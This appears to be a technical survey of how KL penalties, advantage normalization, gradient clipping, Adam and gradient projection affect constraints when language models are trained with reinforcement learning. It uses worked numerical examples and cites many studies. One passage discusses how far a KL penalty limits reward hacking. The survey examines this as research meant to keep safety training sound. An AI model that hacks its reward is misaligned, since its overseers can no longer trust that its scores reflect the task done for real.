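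With k1 in the loss, the Qwen model at β = 0.05 performed much like a model trained without a penalty, as the derivation predicts. Its training became unstable at β = 1. The Llama model's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. The penalty term averages zero but still adds noise, and a larger β adds more. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.

The two stable set-ups differed in quality. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by the following average relative margins:

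| Model | Maths tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward, which the libraries VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL offer as a setting. Their other correction uses the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores both terms of the gradient. In a shorter run at β = 0.1, every correct set-up beat k3 in the loss alone. Of these, k1 in the reward did best on maths and k3 in both places did best on the science questions.

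These scores measure accuracy, not how well the penalty limits drift, and accuracy was usually higher with less penalty. Raising β lowered the scores, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, a 4-billion-parameter model did best with no penalty. Putting k3 in the loss, which gives the wrong gradient, also kept the policy closer to the reference by the swapped measure, KL(π₀ ‖ π), than putting k1 in the reward did, and entropy was higher. Someone who mainly wants to keep the reference's refusals could reasonably prefer the biased version, although Shah and colleagues did not measure refusals.

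The penalty was more clearly useful in further runs where the sampling policy lagged well behind the current one. Training became unstable without a penalty, but a coefficient of only 0.005 kept it stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. None of the four set-ups has an exactly correct gradient here, because the samples no longer come from the current policy.

### Fixing the estimate inside the loss

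A trainer can also repair the penalty without moving it to the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, multiplies k3 by the probability ratio r = π/μ and differentiates the product. Since ∇r = r · ∇log π and ∇k3 = (1 − u) · ∇log π, the result is

∇(r · k3) = r · (k3 + 1 − u) · ∇log π = r · log(π/π₀) · ∇log π

The u terms cancel, leaving the k1 gradient for that token, corrected for old data. In the example above, a sampled "Sorry" has a weight of −39 under plain k3 and −3.7 after the correction. According to DeepSeek's report, the large, unbounded weights under plain k3 make updates noisy, which degrades the model's output and destabilizes training.

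k2 in the loss has the same gradient as the corrected version when r = 1, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites two analyses that recommend it for this reason. It also avoids the exponential in k3, which matters when a trainer compares whole responses instead of tokens. If a response has become 20 nats less likely than under the reference, u is about 485 million, while k2 is 200. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) chose k2 for that reason.

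These repairs still miss part of the gradient when applied token by token. An opening word affects the text that follows, and therefore how far the rest of the response departs from the reference. Suppose "Sure" has a log-ratio log(π/π₀) of 0.18 and leads into 200 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.01. A token-level penalty pushes against "Sure" with a weight of 0.18, but the full gradient gives it a weight of 2.18. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) add the missing part in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* by summing the log-ratios from each token to the end of the response. In their main large-model experiment on maths, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, with less drift and higher entropy than the usual penalties in the loss. The correction could matter a good deal for safety because an early token, such as the first word of a refusal, has the most text after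 it, but the experiments covered only maths.

### Dividing advantages weakens the penalty

GRPO divides the reward advantages by the group's standard deviation σ but leaves a KL term in the loss as it is. For one prompt with a reward of 0 or 1 and a large group, the update is

∇p / σ − β · ∇KL = (1/σ) · (∇p − βσ · ∇KL)

where p is the pass rate. The factor outside the brackets only changes the length of the step. Relative to reward, the penalty's coefficient is βσ instead of β, and σ = √(p(1 − p)). At a pass rate of 99 per cent σ is about 0.1, so the penalty has a tenth of its nominal strength. The same is true at 1 per cent, which is where a newly discovered exploit might start.

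Real groups are small, and this softens the effect. When all eight responses pass, the reward contributes nothing and the penalty acts alone. Averaging over all possible groups gives these relative strengths:

| Pass rate | Very large group | Group of 64 | Group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | about 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

As the pass rate approaches 0 or 100 per cent, the penalty's relative strength for a group of G responses approaches 1/√(G − 1), which is 0.38 for eight responses. It is lower if the trainer discards groups whose responses all pass or all fail, because this also removes the KL terms from the groups where the penalty was the only term with any effect. At a 99 per cent pass rate with groups of eight, the relative strength then falls to 0.03.

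The division also moves the optimum. At β = 1, a model that starts at a pass rate of 50 per cent should stop at 73 per cent without the division, but with it, in groups of eight, the model stops at about 91 per cent. Yao and colleagues show that in very large groups the trainer in effect maximizes 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of p. The slope of that function grows without limit near p = 1, faster than the slope of the KL, so once a policy is close enough to a perfect score, no finite β can stop it from moving closer.

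Rewards on other scales can have the opposite effect. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 within a group, the penalty is three times as strong relative to raw reward as β suggests. In both cases the strength changes during training. In a comparison of techniques for mathematical reasoning, Liu and colleagues saw the standard deviation of the rewards drop quickly on easy data, so a penalty outside the division would have weakened as the model learned to solve the problems. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) still uses this set-up, dividing by the group's standard deviation and putting k3 in the loss.

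*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) varied the training recipe for small language models and recorded how many successful groups each run needed. Runs that combined a KL penalty with β = 1 and a divided advantage needed about as many as runs with neither. This is consistent with the division strengthening the reward relative to the penalty, but the study did not report drift for this comparison.

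### Putting the penalty inside the division

If the trainer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing, it divides both by the same standard deviation, so within a group the KL keeps its weight of β relative to the reward. But when every response in the group passes, only the KL estimates vary, so β cancels, as the bonus coefficient did in Wang's Dark Room experiments. Suppose eight correct responses have summed log-ratios with a standard deviation of 1 nat. At β = 0.04, their scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, and dividing by it multiplies the differences between them by 25.

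Yao and colleagues therefore argue against putting the KL penalty in the reward for GRPO, and they observed the collapse they had predicted. This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, who found that placement the best option. The results probably differ because Shah and colleagues never divided by the standard deviation. Their main experiments subtracted the average reward of the other responses to the same problem, and their experiments on old data used Dr. GRPO, which also only subtracts a mean.

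Adding the penalty after normalization, as Yao and colleagues do, avoids the magnified noise but leaves the coefficient at βσ relative to reward. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids both problems. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* similarly finds that mean-only normalization, together with the intended direction of KL, restores an objective much like the standard one.

### Clipping the log-ratio

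Some trainers also clip the log-ratio of a whole response, ℓ = log(π/π₀), to a range from −τ to τ, so that a few extreme responses don't dominate the estimate. The penalty on any one response then cannot exceed βτ, which is 0.4 when β = 0.04 and τ = 10. Without clipping, a response with a log-ratio of 50 would incur a penalty of 2, enough to outweigh a reward of 1, but clipping leaves it with a net reward of 0.6. If the penalty is a term in the loss, a clipped response has no KL gradient.

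Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, work out the trade-off. Their bound on the error in the measured objective has two terms that depend on τ:

- **Noise**, which is proportional to 1 + 2βτ and shrinks with more prompts and responses.
- **A changed objective**, which is β times the average amount by which |ℓ| exceeds τ. More data do not reduce it.

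The bound is smallest when the share of responses that the trainer clips equals

2 · ( √(L / 2n) + √(L / 2nK) )

for n prompts with K responses each, where L = log(4/δ) and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. At δ = 0.05 and eight responses per prompt, the rule clips 13 per cent of responses with 1,000 prompts and 4 per cent with 10,000. With 16 prompts the formula exceeds 1 and the best threshold is zero, which removes the penalty altogether.

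That last case shows why the rule isn't suitable for setting a safety limit. The rule minimizes the error in estimating a fixed policy's objective, so it can remove the penalty when keeping it would make the estimate too noisy. It also clips the responses that have moved furthest from the reference. Tang and colleagues describe the batch-based version as a practical heuristic because their theorems assume that τ was fixed in advance.

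### Who still uses the penalty?

Several recent open recipes have dropped the KL penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removes it to simplify the objective. It still divides advantages by the group's deviation, and it takes one update per batch, so ratio clipping has no effect either. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and maths, removes the penalty because two copies of the model did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs without a KL term on a 120-billion-parameter model, in areas such as software engineering and tool use. The last two recipes subtract the mean reward but do not divide by the deviation.

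DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps the corrected penalty, subtracts only the mean, and varies the coefficient by domain. Its developers found that a weak penalty or none could work better for maths. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains models not to use knowledge from after a cutoff date. It keeps a penalty towards the frozen base model but applies it only to content tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the frozen reference with a moving average of the policy's own weights, which limits how fast the policy drifts more than how far.

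The reasons for dropping the penalty are therefore lower memory use, simplicity and better maths scores. There is less evidence on how dropping it affects safety, and most of that evidence is indirect.

The clearest failures concern stability. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without its KL term collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task. But that term penalized distance from the sampling policy, so it limited the size of each update rather than total drift from the reference policy. *ARMOR* (2026) addresses a failure late in training, when training reward keeps rising while validation accuracy collapses, and warns that an ordinary KL penalty can still let the policy collapse onto a few high-reward patterns. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gradually moved further from the reference policy while its rewards rose, which by itself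 is neither good nor bad.

The evidence supports a limited role for the KL penalty in preventing reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried a range of coefficients on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes text. Higher values kept drift low but also restricted exploration. A method that suppressed updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher true reward at a moderate KL. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the penalty bounds how much the probability of hacking can change, but not in which direction. The penalty therefore guarantees a low rate of hacking only if the reference policy rarely hacks and the KL stays small.

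*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) gives the main theoretical reason to worry less. It bounds the change in a model's safety by the covariance between safety and success at the task, so safety does not change on a prompt where safe and unsafe responses are equally likely to earn the reward. This is because, when the reward is 0 or 1, the formula for the best policy makes all successful responses more likely by the same factor. The unsafe share of them therefore stays the same as under the reference policy, however small β is.

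This argument fails at β = 0. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then does not depend on the base model. Every policy that always succeeds is equally good, including one whose successful responses are all unsafe. The starting point, the sampled data and the optimizer determine which of these policies the training approaches.

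## What do gradient clipping and Adam do to a constraint's gradient?

Gradient clipping and Adam act on the gradient after the trainer has combined the reward, cost and any KL term into one vector. Clipping preserves the balance between reward and constraint within a batch, but it can reverse that balance across batches, and then no constraint multiplier, however large, can restore it. Adam also weakens rare penalties, but a larger multiplier can compensate for that.

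### One batch and many batches

Clipping by global norm compares the length of the gradient g with a threshold c:

clipped g = min(1, c / ‖g‖) · g

Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, quote a clipping threshold of 1.0 from the training recipes of GPT-3 and Llama 2. Clipping shrinks every entry of the gradient by the same factor, so it preserves the balance within a batch. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, show that if every step uses the exact gradient, clipping can slow training but does not change where it can settle.

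In practice, trainers sample batches and scale each batch's gradient by its own clipping factor. Suppose nine batches in ten contain no violation and push a weight by +1, towards reward. The tenth contains a rare harm, and the penalty pushes the weight by −20.

| Penalty's push | Average without clipping | Average with clipping at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| −20 | −1.1 | +0.8 |
| −200 | −19.1 | +0.8 |

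With a penalty gradient of −20, the average gradient should move the weight away from harm, but clipping cuts the penalty to −1, so the weight moves towards harm instead. Raising the multiplier tenfold has no effect because the penalty is still clipped to −1. If the −20 came from a multiplier of 10 and a cost gradient of length 2, clipping reduces the effective multiplier to 0.5. It would have to exceed 4.5 to outweigh the nine reward batches.

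This breaks the assumption a Lagrangian method needs, that raising the multiplier eventually lowers the cost. The measured cost stays above the limit, so the multiplier keeps growing. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example of this growth, in which an agent had to satisfy an impossible constraint, never touching the ground. The multiplier rose without limit until the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. Normalizing the multipliers kept them bounded.

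Convergence proofs offer little reassurance here. Zhang and colleagues' proof for PPO with temporal-logic constraints assumes a fixed bound on the gradient's bias. In the example, the bias is 1.9, which exceeds the length of the true gradient, and it grows to 19.9 when the multiplier is ten times as large.

*U-Clip* (Elesedy and Hutter, 2023) gives an example in which clipping is exactly equivalent to changing the objective. The loss is |4x − 1| a quarter of the time and |x + 1| otherwise, and the average loss is lowest at x = 0.25. Clipping at 2 halves the gradient of the rarer loss, which has the same effect as halving that loss's weight. The reweighted loss is lowest at x = −1. In the paper's simulation, gradient descent reached 0.25 without clipping and −1 with it.

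### When the effect shrinks

Mixing violations and ordinary responses in the same batch helps because the trainer averages the gradients before clipping them. Suppose one response in ten is harmful, and each harmful response pushes by −20 while each ordinary one pushes by +1. In random batches of ten, 35 per cent contain no violation and push by +1, while clipping reduces the push from the others to −1. The average is −0.30, which has the right sign. Seven is the smallest batch size that gives the right sign. If only one response in a thousand is harmful, the batch size must be at least 693, even with a penalty large enough to reach the clipping threshold.

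The problem is also smaller when violations are frequent. If the gradients from batches without violations reach the clipping threshold, violations must appear in more than half of all batches before the penalty can outweigh those gradients. The penalty can outweigh them once violations appear in more than 9 per cent of batches if their length is only a tenth of the threshold.

The threshold matters relative to the noise. Koloskova and colleagues prove that clipped training can in general bring the length of the true gradient down only to about

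min( σ, σ² / c )

where σ is the typical distance of a batch's gradient from the average. In the nine-batch example σ is 6.3, so a true gradient of 1.1 is well within the error that the theory allows. Averaging over four times as many responses halves σ, and once σ is below c it cuts the bound to a quarter. Raising the multiplier tenfold does the opposite, because it raises σ to about 60. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) similarly proves that the clipped average still points downhill if the threshold is large enough relative to the noise.

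An adaptive clipping threshold is not necessarily safer than a fixed one. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) analyses clipping at a chosen percentile of recent gradient sizes. In one of its examples, a rare term adds r to the gradient with probability ω, and the best value of the parameter x is −rω. With ω = 0.05 and clipping at the 95th percentile, training that starts above zero settles at 0, which would be the best value without the rare term. It settles there whether r is 20 or 200, even though the best value is −1 in the first case and −10 in the second.

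Trainers can check for the problem by logging how often they clip batches with and without violations. A large gap between the two rates would be a warning. Some gap is likely, since Garg and colleagues found that the extreme advantages in their robot-control runs were mainly negative, and a harm penalty also produces negative advantages. GRPO's normalization limits how large a cost's advantage can become, so the reversal is more likely when the multiplier is applied to raw costs or after normalization.

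No experiment found so far varies the gradient-clipping threshold under a safety constraint. The nearest evidence comes from *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which varied the weight on a safety gradient from 0.5 to 100. At weights above 10, safety improved little while accuracy on the main task kept falling. Clipping could explain this pattern, because the clipped update hardly changes once the safety gradient dominates every batch. However, the model may also have had little harm left to remove, and the study did not test clipping.

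### Alternatives to one clip on the total

A trainer can instead clip the reward and cost gradients separately, then apply the multiplier. In the nine-batch example, clipping shrinks the cost gradient from 2 to 1, and a multiplier of 10 makes the penalty −10. The average is then −0.1, or −9.1 with a multiplier of 100. The multiplier has to exceed 9, compared with 4.5 without clipping, but a Lagrangian method can find that value. If the trainer clips the cost gradient after applying the multiplier, the penalty is again limited to −1.

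Separate clipping has drawbacks. It changes the balance between gradients within a batch. For example, clipping at a norm of 1 changes the ratio between a reward gradient of 0.5 and a cost gradient of 4 from 1 to 8 to 1 to 2. The total length also grows with the multiplier, and the trainer has to compute each gradient separately. In a related approach, *CSPO* weights its constraint by the inverse square of the constraint's gradient norm. That norm can be noisy in small batches, so CSPO regularizes the weight to keep it stable.

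Dividing the whole loss by 1 + λ before clipping, as OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian does, also restores the multiplier's influence. At λ = 10, each reward batch pushes by only 0.09, while clipping reduces the penalty's push from −1.8 to −1. The average push is then −0.02 instead of +0.8. The penalty outweighs the reward once λ exceeds 8.

U-Clip, a method by Elesedy and Hutter, saves whatever clipping removes and adds it to the next batch's gradient. In the nine-batch example, ordinary clipping with a threshold of 2 gives an average of +0.7. With the same threshold, U-Clip applies −2 for the harmful batch and the next six batches, then +1 for the remaining three. The ten updates add up to −11, the same total as without clipping.

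Elesedy and Hutter's guarantee for U-Clip requires the threshold to exceed the average gradient in magnitude. At ten times the multiplier, the average is −19.1, so the clipped remainder that U-Clip saves grows by 171 every ten batches. If violations then stopped, the remainder from each earlier ten-batch cycle would cause 57 more full-strength steps against a harm that had ended. Elesedy and Hutter tested U-Clip on image classification, not reinforcement learning.

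### When the KL penalty causes the spike

A penalty on drift can also produce the large gradient that triggers clipping. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, write the gradient of the KL penalty as

average of ( log(π / π₀) + 1 ) · ∇log π

The factor in brackets grows slowly but without limit as the reference probability π₀ approaches zero. For a token with π = 0.5, it is 14 when π₀ is one in a million and 28 when π₀ is one in a trillion. Melo and colleagues measured the largest gradient norms before clipping and report that the KL penalty made them explode. They point out that clipping shortens such a gradient without changing its direction, so the update can still destabilize training.

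A spike in the KL gradient can cause clipping to shrink the gradient of a harm constraint in the same batch. Suppose the reward and the harm constraint each contribute a gradient of length 0.5, the KL term contributes one of length 50, and all three are at right angles. Clipping the combined gradient to length 1 reduces the constraint's contribution to about 0.01.

The formula describes the true KL gradient. When the loss uses GRPO's usual k3 term, the spikes come instead from tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference, as in the earlier "Sorry" example.

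Melo and colleagues' remedy, Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), removes the tokens that would cause the largest changes:

1. For each token, CAPO predicts the weight change that the token alone would cause, using only the model's last layer and Adam's update rule.
2. From that change it estimates the effect on the objective and the KL between the old and new policies.
3. It drops the token if the KL estimate exceeds 0.0001 or if the estimated objective changes by more than 0.01 in either direction.

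The tests of CAPO used a 7-billion-parameter maths model, a learning rate five times the standard one and batches a twelfth of the standard size. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and a simpler policy-gradient method all collapsed. CAPO stayed stable and needed a thirtieth of the responses that GRPO needed at standard settings on the MATH dataset, and a ninth on a set of eight tests. It dropped at most about 8 per cent of tokens early on and less than 2 per cent later. The usual safeguards did worse. A KL coefficient of 1 reduced the instability but lowered accuracy, and ratio clipping at 0.2 did not prevent collapse when the trainer reused each batch two or five times.

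Melo and colleagues added the same masking to Dr. GRPO and the simpler method. The masking prevented collapse when the predicted step used Adam's formula, but not when it used plain gradient descent.

CAPO's theorem that the policy improves doesn't cover these experiments, because it requires every accepted group of tokens to have a predicted improvement above a positive threshold, and the experiments also accepted tokens with small predicted losses. The main runs also had no KL penalty to limit drift, so masking replaced that penalty rather than repairing it. Nobody has tested whether masking is worse than clipping for a harm constraint, but it might be, because a severe violation with a large penalty is the kind of sample that CAPO would drop.

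### From clipped gradients to clipped advantages

Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, derive a method called Advantage Clipped Policy Optimization (ACPO) from gradient clipping. They start with policy mirror descent, which changes the probabilities in each situation directly:

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp( η · A(s, a) )

Here the advantages act as the gradient, and η is the step size. Gradient clipping multiplies all the advantages in a situation s by α / max(α, ‖A(s, ·)‖), which keeps their proportions. A language-model trainer has advantages only for sampled tokens, so it can't compute that norm. ACPO instead clips r · A, the product of each token's probability ratio and advantage, to the range from −α to α. It also drops mirror descent's KL term.

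Mirror descent with clipping shrinks a large penalty, but ACPO's objective is flat outside the clipping range, so a token whose penalty takes it outside that range gets no gradient. Suppose a harmful token has a reward advantage of 1, a cost advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1, with α = 3. At λ = 3.9 the combined advantage is −2.9 and the penalty acts at full strength. At λ = 4.1 it is −3.1 and the token has no gradient. ACPO's clipping also doesn't depend on whether the token has become more or less likely. If a token with an advantage of −1 has become four times as likely, PPO still lowers its probability, but ACPO with α = 3 gives it no gradient.

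The choice of α therefore has to suit the group size. A single violation in a group of eight has a normalized cost of up to 2.65, so with λ = 1 and equal rewards, α = 2 would remove its gradient from the first step. Huang and colleagues used α = 2 only with groups of four, where the largest possible advantage is 1.73.

Across four models, ACPO raised the best accuracy on maths, with no safety constraint, by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points over PPO and by 0.6 to 1.5 points over GRPO. Its convergence theorems cover the mirror-descent version, in which penalties shrink but don't disappear. A variant that capped the size of a token's contribution to the update but kept its gradient would be safer for a constraint. Huang and colleagues note that CISPO already does this for probability ratios.

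### How Adam responds to a multiplier

For a weight with gradient g, Adam's two running averages and its step are

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

step = learning rate · m / (√v + ε)

The constant ε is very small. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives the usual settings as β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, while Heilman and Mohanty list β₂ = 0.95 for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

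Multiplying every gradient by 10 multiplies both m and √v by 10, so Adam's step stays the same. The original paper, *Adam* (2014), lists this as an advantage. Without gradient clipping, dividing the loss by 1 + λ therefore has almost no effect when λ is constant, because Adam already keeps steps from growing with the multiplier.

According to *Unit Scaling* (2023), Adam exactly cancels a factor on the gradient only if ε is zero and the factor stays the same throughout training. A changing multiplier breaks the second condition. If a steady gradient suddenly grows tenfold, then at β₂ = 0.999 Adam's step grows to 5.2 times its old size within 17 updates and takes about 3,000 updates to return to within 3 per cent of its old size. At β₂ = 0.95, the step never exceeds 1.1 times its old size. Dividing by 1 + λ can therefore still smooth out sudden changes.

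Adam scales each weight's gradient separately. If a weight affects only the cost, it takes the same steps whatever constant multiplies the cost. If it affects both reward and cost, Adam divides both gradients by the same √v, so the multiplier still sets their balance. Because each weight has its own divisor, Adam also changes the direction of the whole update, which matters especially for projection methods.

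### Rare penalties under Adam

Adam's divisor changes over time, which can weaken a rare penalty. Suppose 99 batches each push by +1 and the hundredth contains a violation. The table shows how large the penalty's push must be to outweigh the reward when β₁ = 0.9.

| Update rule | Push needed |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 99 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | About 101 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | About 350 |
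| Gradient clipping at 1, with or without Adam | No push is enough |

With β₂ = 0.95, Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, reflects only about the last 20 batches. It is large just after the constraint violation, when the penalty acts, and then falls. Adam divides each step by √v, so later reward steps grow. A Lagrangian method can correct this by raising the multiplier to about 3.5 times the value it would otherwise need, but raising the multiplier can't correct for clipping.

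Reddi and colleagues proved that this weakening can reverse the direction of training. In their example, one large gradient opposes two small ones, and Adam moves to the worst point in the allowed range. Their general theorem covers settings with β₁ < √β₂. Heilman and Mohanty extend the result to every fixed choice of β₁ and β₂, and to variants such as AdamW and Muon.

At usual settings, though, Adam moves the wrong way in Heilman and Mohanty's example only when the gradients almost cancel. The example has one gradient slightly larger than 2 against two of −1. With β₁ = 0.9, the large gradient has to be below about 2.00005 at β₂ = 0.999, or about 2.003 at β₂ = 0.95. AMSGrad, a variant by Reddi and colleagues, divides by the largest v so far. In the table's example, the divisor would stop changing, so the push needed would be 99 again. But a single extreme gradient would shrink all later steps.

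Ordinary Adam has a milder version of that problem. At β₂ = 0.999, one gradient of 100 among gradients of 1 cuts the following reward steps to about 30 per cent of their normal size once its direct effect on the updates has faded. After 2,300 updates, they are still at only 71 per cent. This is a good reason to clip before the optimizer, and it is why Elesedy and Hutter do so.

### Momentum delays the response

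The running average m also delays Adam's response to a changed multiplier. If a higher multiplier flips a steady gradient from +1 to −1, m stays positive for six more updates at β₁ = 0.9, so the policy keeps moving towards harm for those six updates.

Lagrangian methods already respond late to violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel's *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) shows the multiplier and the violation oscillating a quarter of a cycle apart. Momentum adds to the lag. In the earlier example of ordinary and dubious requests, the share of dubious requests that the model helped with peaked at 54 per cent. Replacing each gradient with Adam's running average, without the division by √v, raises the peak to 91 per cent. The multiplier overshoots to 10 instead of 4, and the model then refuses every dubious request for about 90 updates instead of 20.

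The example exaggerates the effect for trainers that take hundreds of optimizer steps between multiplier updates, because m catches up to the new multiplier within a few dozen steps. The full delay applies to a GRPO trainer that takes one step per batch and updates the multiplier each time.

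## Does a projected update stay projected?

Gradient projection protects a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, by removing from each update the part that would change it. Gradient clipping preserves this protection, but Adam does not, because it scales each weight's update separately and can put back some of the removed part. In one study of safety training, the part put back was about 4 per cent of each projected step's length. A second projection after Adam removes it with little downside.

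### How projection works

Let n be the gradient of the loss on a set of refusal examples. A small change x in the weights changes that loss by approximately n·x, so a change with n·x = 0 leaves it the same to first order. To turn a task gradient g into such a change, the trainer subtracts the part of g that lies along n:

projected g = g − (n·g / n·n) · n

With several protected directions, the trainer subtracts the part of the task gradient g that lies in their span. If the matrix P projects onto that span, the projected gradient is g − Pg. CPO and PCPO restrict only movement that would break a cost limit, but this projection blocks movement both ways along every protected direction, so the task gradient can't improve the protected behaviour either.

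*SafeAnchor* (2026) uses projection to keep fine-tuning for specialist domains away from directions that matter for safety. Because strict projection can limit learning, the method restores some of the removed component of the update in layers where safety is less concentrated.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea in reverse, removing from each safety gradient the part that would affect general abilities. It estimates the protected directions from small sets of general data and refreshes them periodically. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised the average gain across safety and capability tests from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent.

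### A two-weight example

Suppose a model has two weights, the protected direction is (1, 1), and the task gradient is (2, 0). Projection subtracts (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1).

Clipping this gradient to a length of 1 gives (0.71, −0.71), which still has no component along (1, 1). In general, clipping each entry separately can bring back a component that the projection removed, because it can shrink some entries and not others.

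Adam multiplies each entry by its own scale, which is smaller for weights that have recently had large gradients. If the scales are 1 and 0.1, the projected gradient (1, −1) becomes

(1, −0.1) = 0.55 · (1, −1) + 0.45 · (1, 1)

The step now moves the model along the protected direction. Without projection, the same scales would have given a step of (2, 0), whose component along that direction is (1, 1). Projection has therefore cut the unwanted movement by 55 per cent instead of removing it. The protected component's share of the step's length has fallen only from 71 to 63 per cent.

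In this two-weight example, these uneven scales must come from gradients that the trainer did not project. Every projected gradient is a multiple of (1, −1), so if Adam had received only projected gradients, its two scales would be equal and its update would also be a multiple of (1, −1). In a larger model, projected gradients alone can make the scales uneven, because some weights receive larger gradients than others.

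Two other parts of the optimizer can add to the leak:

- **Momentum** carries old gradients forward. If the protected direction turns from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), momentum that was orthogonal to the old direction has 32 per cent of its length along the new one.
- **Weight decay** pulls every weight towards zero, whatever the gradient. If the weights are (3, 1), a decay of 1 per cent moves them by (−0.03, −0.01), which includes −0.02 · (1, 1). This pull has the same sign at every step until the weights change substantially, so it accumulates.

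### How much leaks in a real model?

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the leak while training three chat models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They first computed the gradients for 200 harmful requests paired with refusals, and used the ten directions that captured most of their energy as the refusal subspace. During training, they projected only the gradients from 100 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, and left those from harmful and ordinary requests unchanged.

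Their measure of leakage is

leak = ‖P D u‖ / ‖D u‖

where u is a projected gradient, D is the diagonal matrix of Adam's scales and P picks out the part in the refusal subspace. They compared this with the same fraction for the unprojected gradient.

| Model | Leak after Adam's scaling | Reduction relative to unprojected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 3.6% | 88.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.1% | 84.1% |
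| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 4.7% | 85.8% |

The reductions imply that roughly 26 to 33 per cent of the scaled gradient's length would lie in the refusal subspace without projection. By the same measure, the reduction from projection in the two-weight example is only 10 per cent. The reduction is probably larger in real models because the leak is a sum over millions of weights, and many of its terms cancel.

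The cancellation is incomplete, though. With a million trainable weights, a random direction would have about 0.3 per cent of its length in a ten-dimensional subspace. A leak of 4 per cent is more than ten times that, so Adam's scales seem to be related to the refusal directions. If the leak kept pointing the same way, over 1,000 steps it would add up to 40 full steps along a protected direction.

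The measurement also leaves out Adam's momentum, which in this set-up carries the unprojected gradients too. It covers only Adam's scales at the end of training. The trainer used no weight decay.

Projection still changed the models' behaviour. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, models trained with projection alone answered 6 to 11 percentage points more of the requests than models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Scores on two safety tests changed by at most one point. Chen and colleagues did not test a version without the leak, so the leak's effect on behaviour is unknown.

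### A bound on the leak

Helcig and Alistarh (2026), in *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds*, bound the leak in terms of how uneven Adam's scales are. They choose how strongly to compress each part of a model while keeping its total size fixed, so their n is the direction that changes the size fastest. Let m be Adam's momentum, which the trainer has made orthogonal to n, and let d be the average of Adam's scales. Then

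n·Dm = n·(D − dI)m + d · (n·m)

The last term is zero, which leaves

|n·Dm| ≤ ‖n‖ · ‖m‖ · (largest gap between any scale and the average)

In the two-weight example, the average scale is 0.55, and each scale differs from it by 0.45. Both vectors have length √2, so the bound is 2 × 0.45 = 0.9, which equals n·Dm. If the scales were equal, the bound would be zero.

For a large model the bound can be very loose, because a single weight with an unusual scale sets it. A related limit applies to the fraction that Chen and colleagues measured. If the largest scale is κ times the smallest, the leak is at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of the step's length. That is 33 per cent for κ = 2 and 82 per cent for κ = 10, so the theory alone guarantees a leak as small as 4 per cent only when the scales are almost equal.

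### Projecting after Adam

The simplest fix is to project the step that Adam produces. In the example, removing the (1, 1) component from (1, −0.1) leaves (0.55, −0.55). If the step already includes momentum and weight decay, the projection also removes anything they add in the removed direction.

Numerical computing already applies projections after Adam. *Structure-preserving model reduction of Hamiltonian systems by learning a symplectic autoencoder* (2024) notes that Adam's step destroys orthogonality, then uses a projection to restore it. *A Comparison of Sparse Solvers for Severely Ill-Conditioned Linear Systems* (2024) projects Adam's update to be tangent to a sphere, then moves the result back onto the sphere.

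Projecting only after Adam can produce a step that worsens task performance. If the task gradient is (1, 2) and the scales are again 1 and 0.1, Adam rescales the gradient to (1, 0.2), and projection changes that to (0.4, −0.4). The inner product of this step with the task gradient is −0.4, so to first order the model gets worse at its task.

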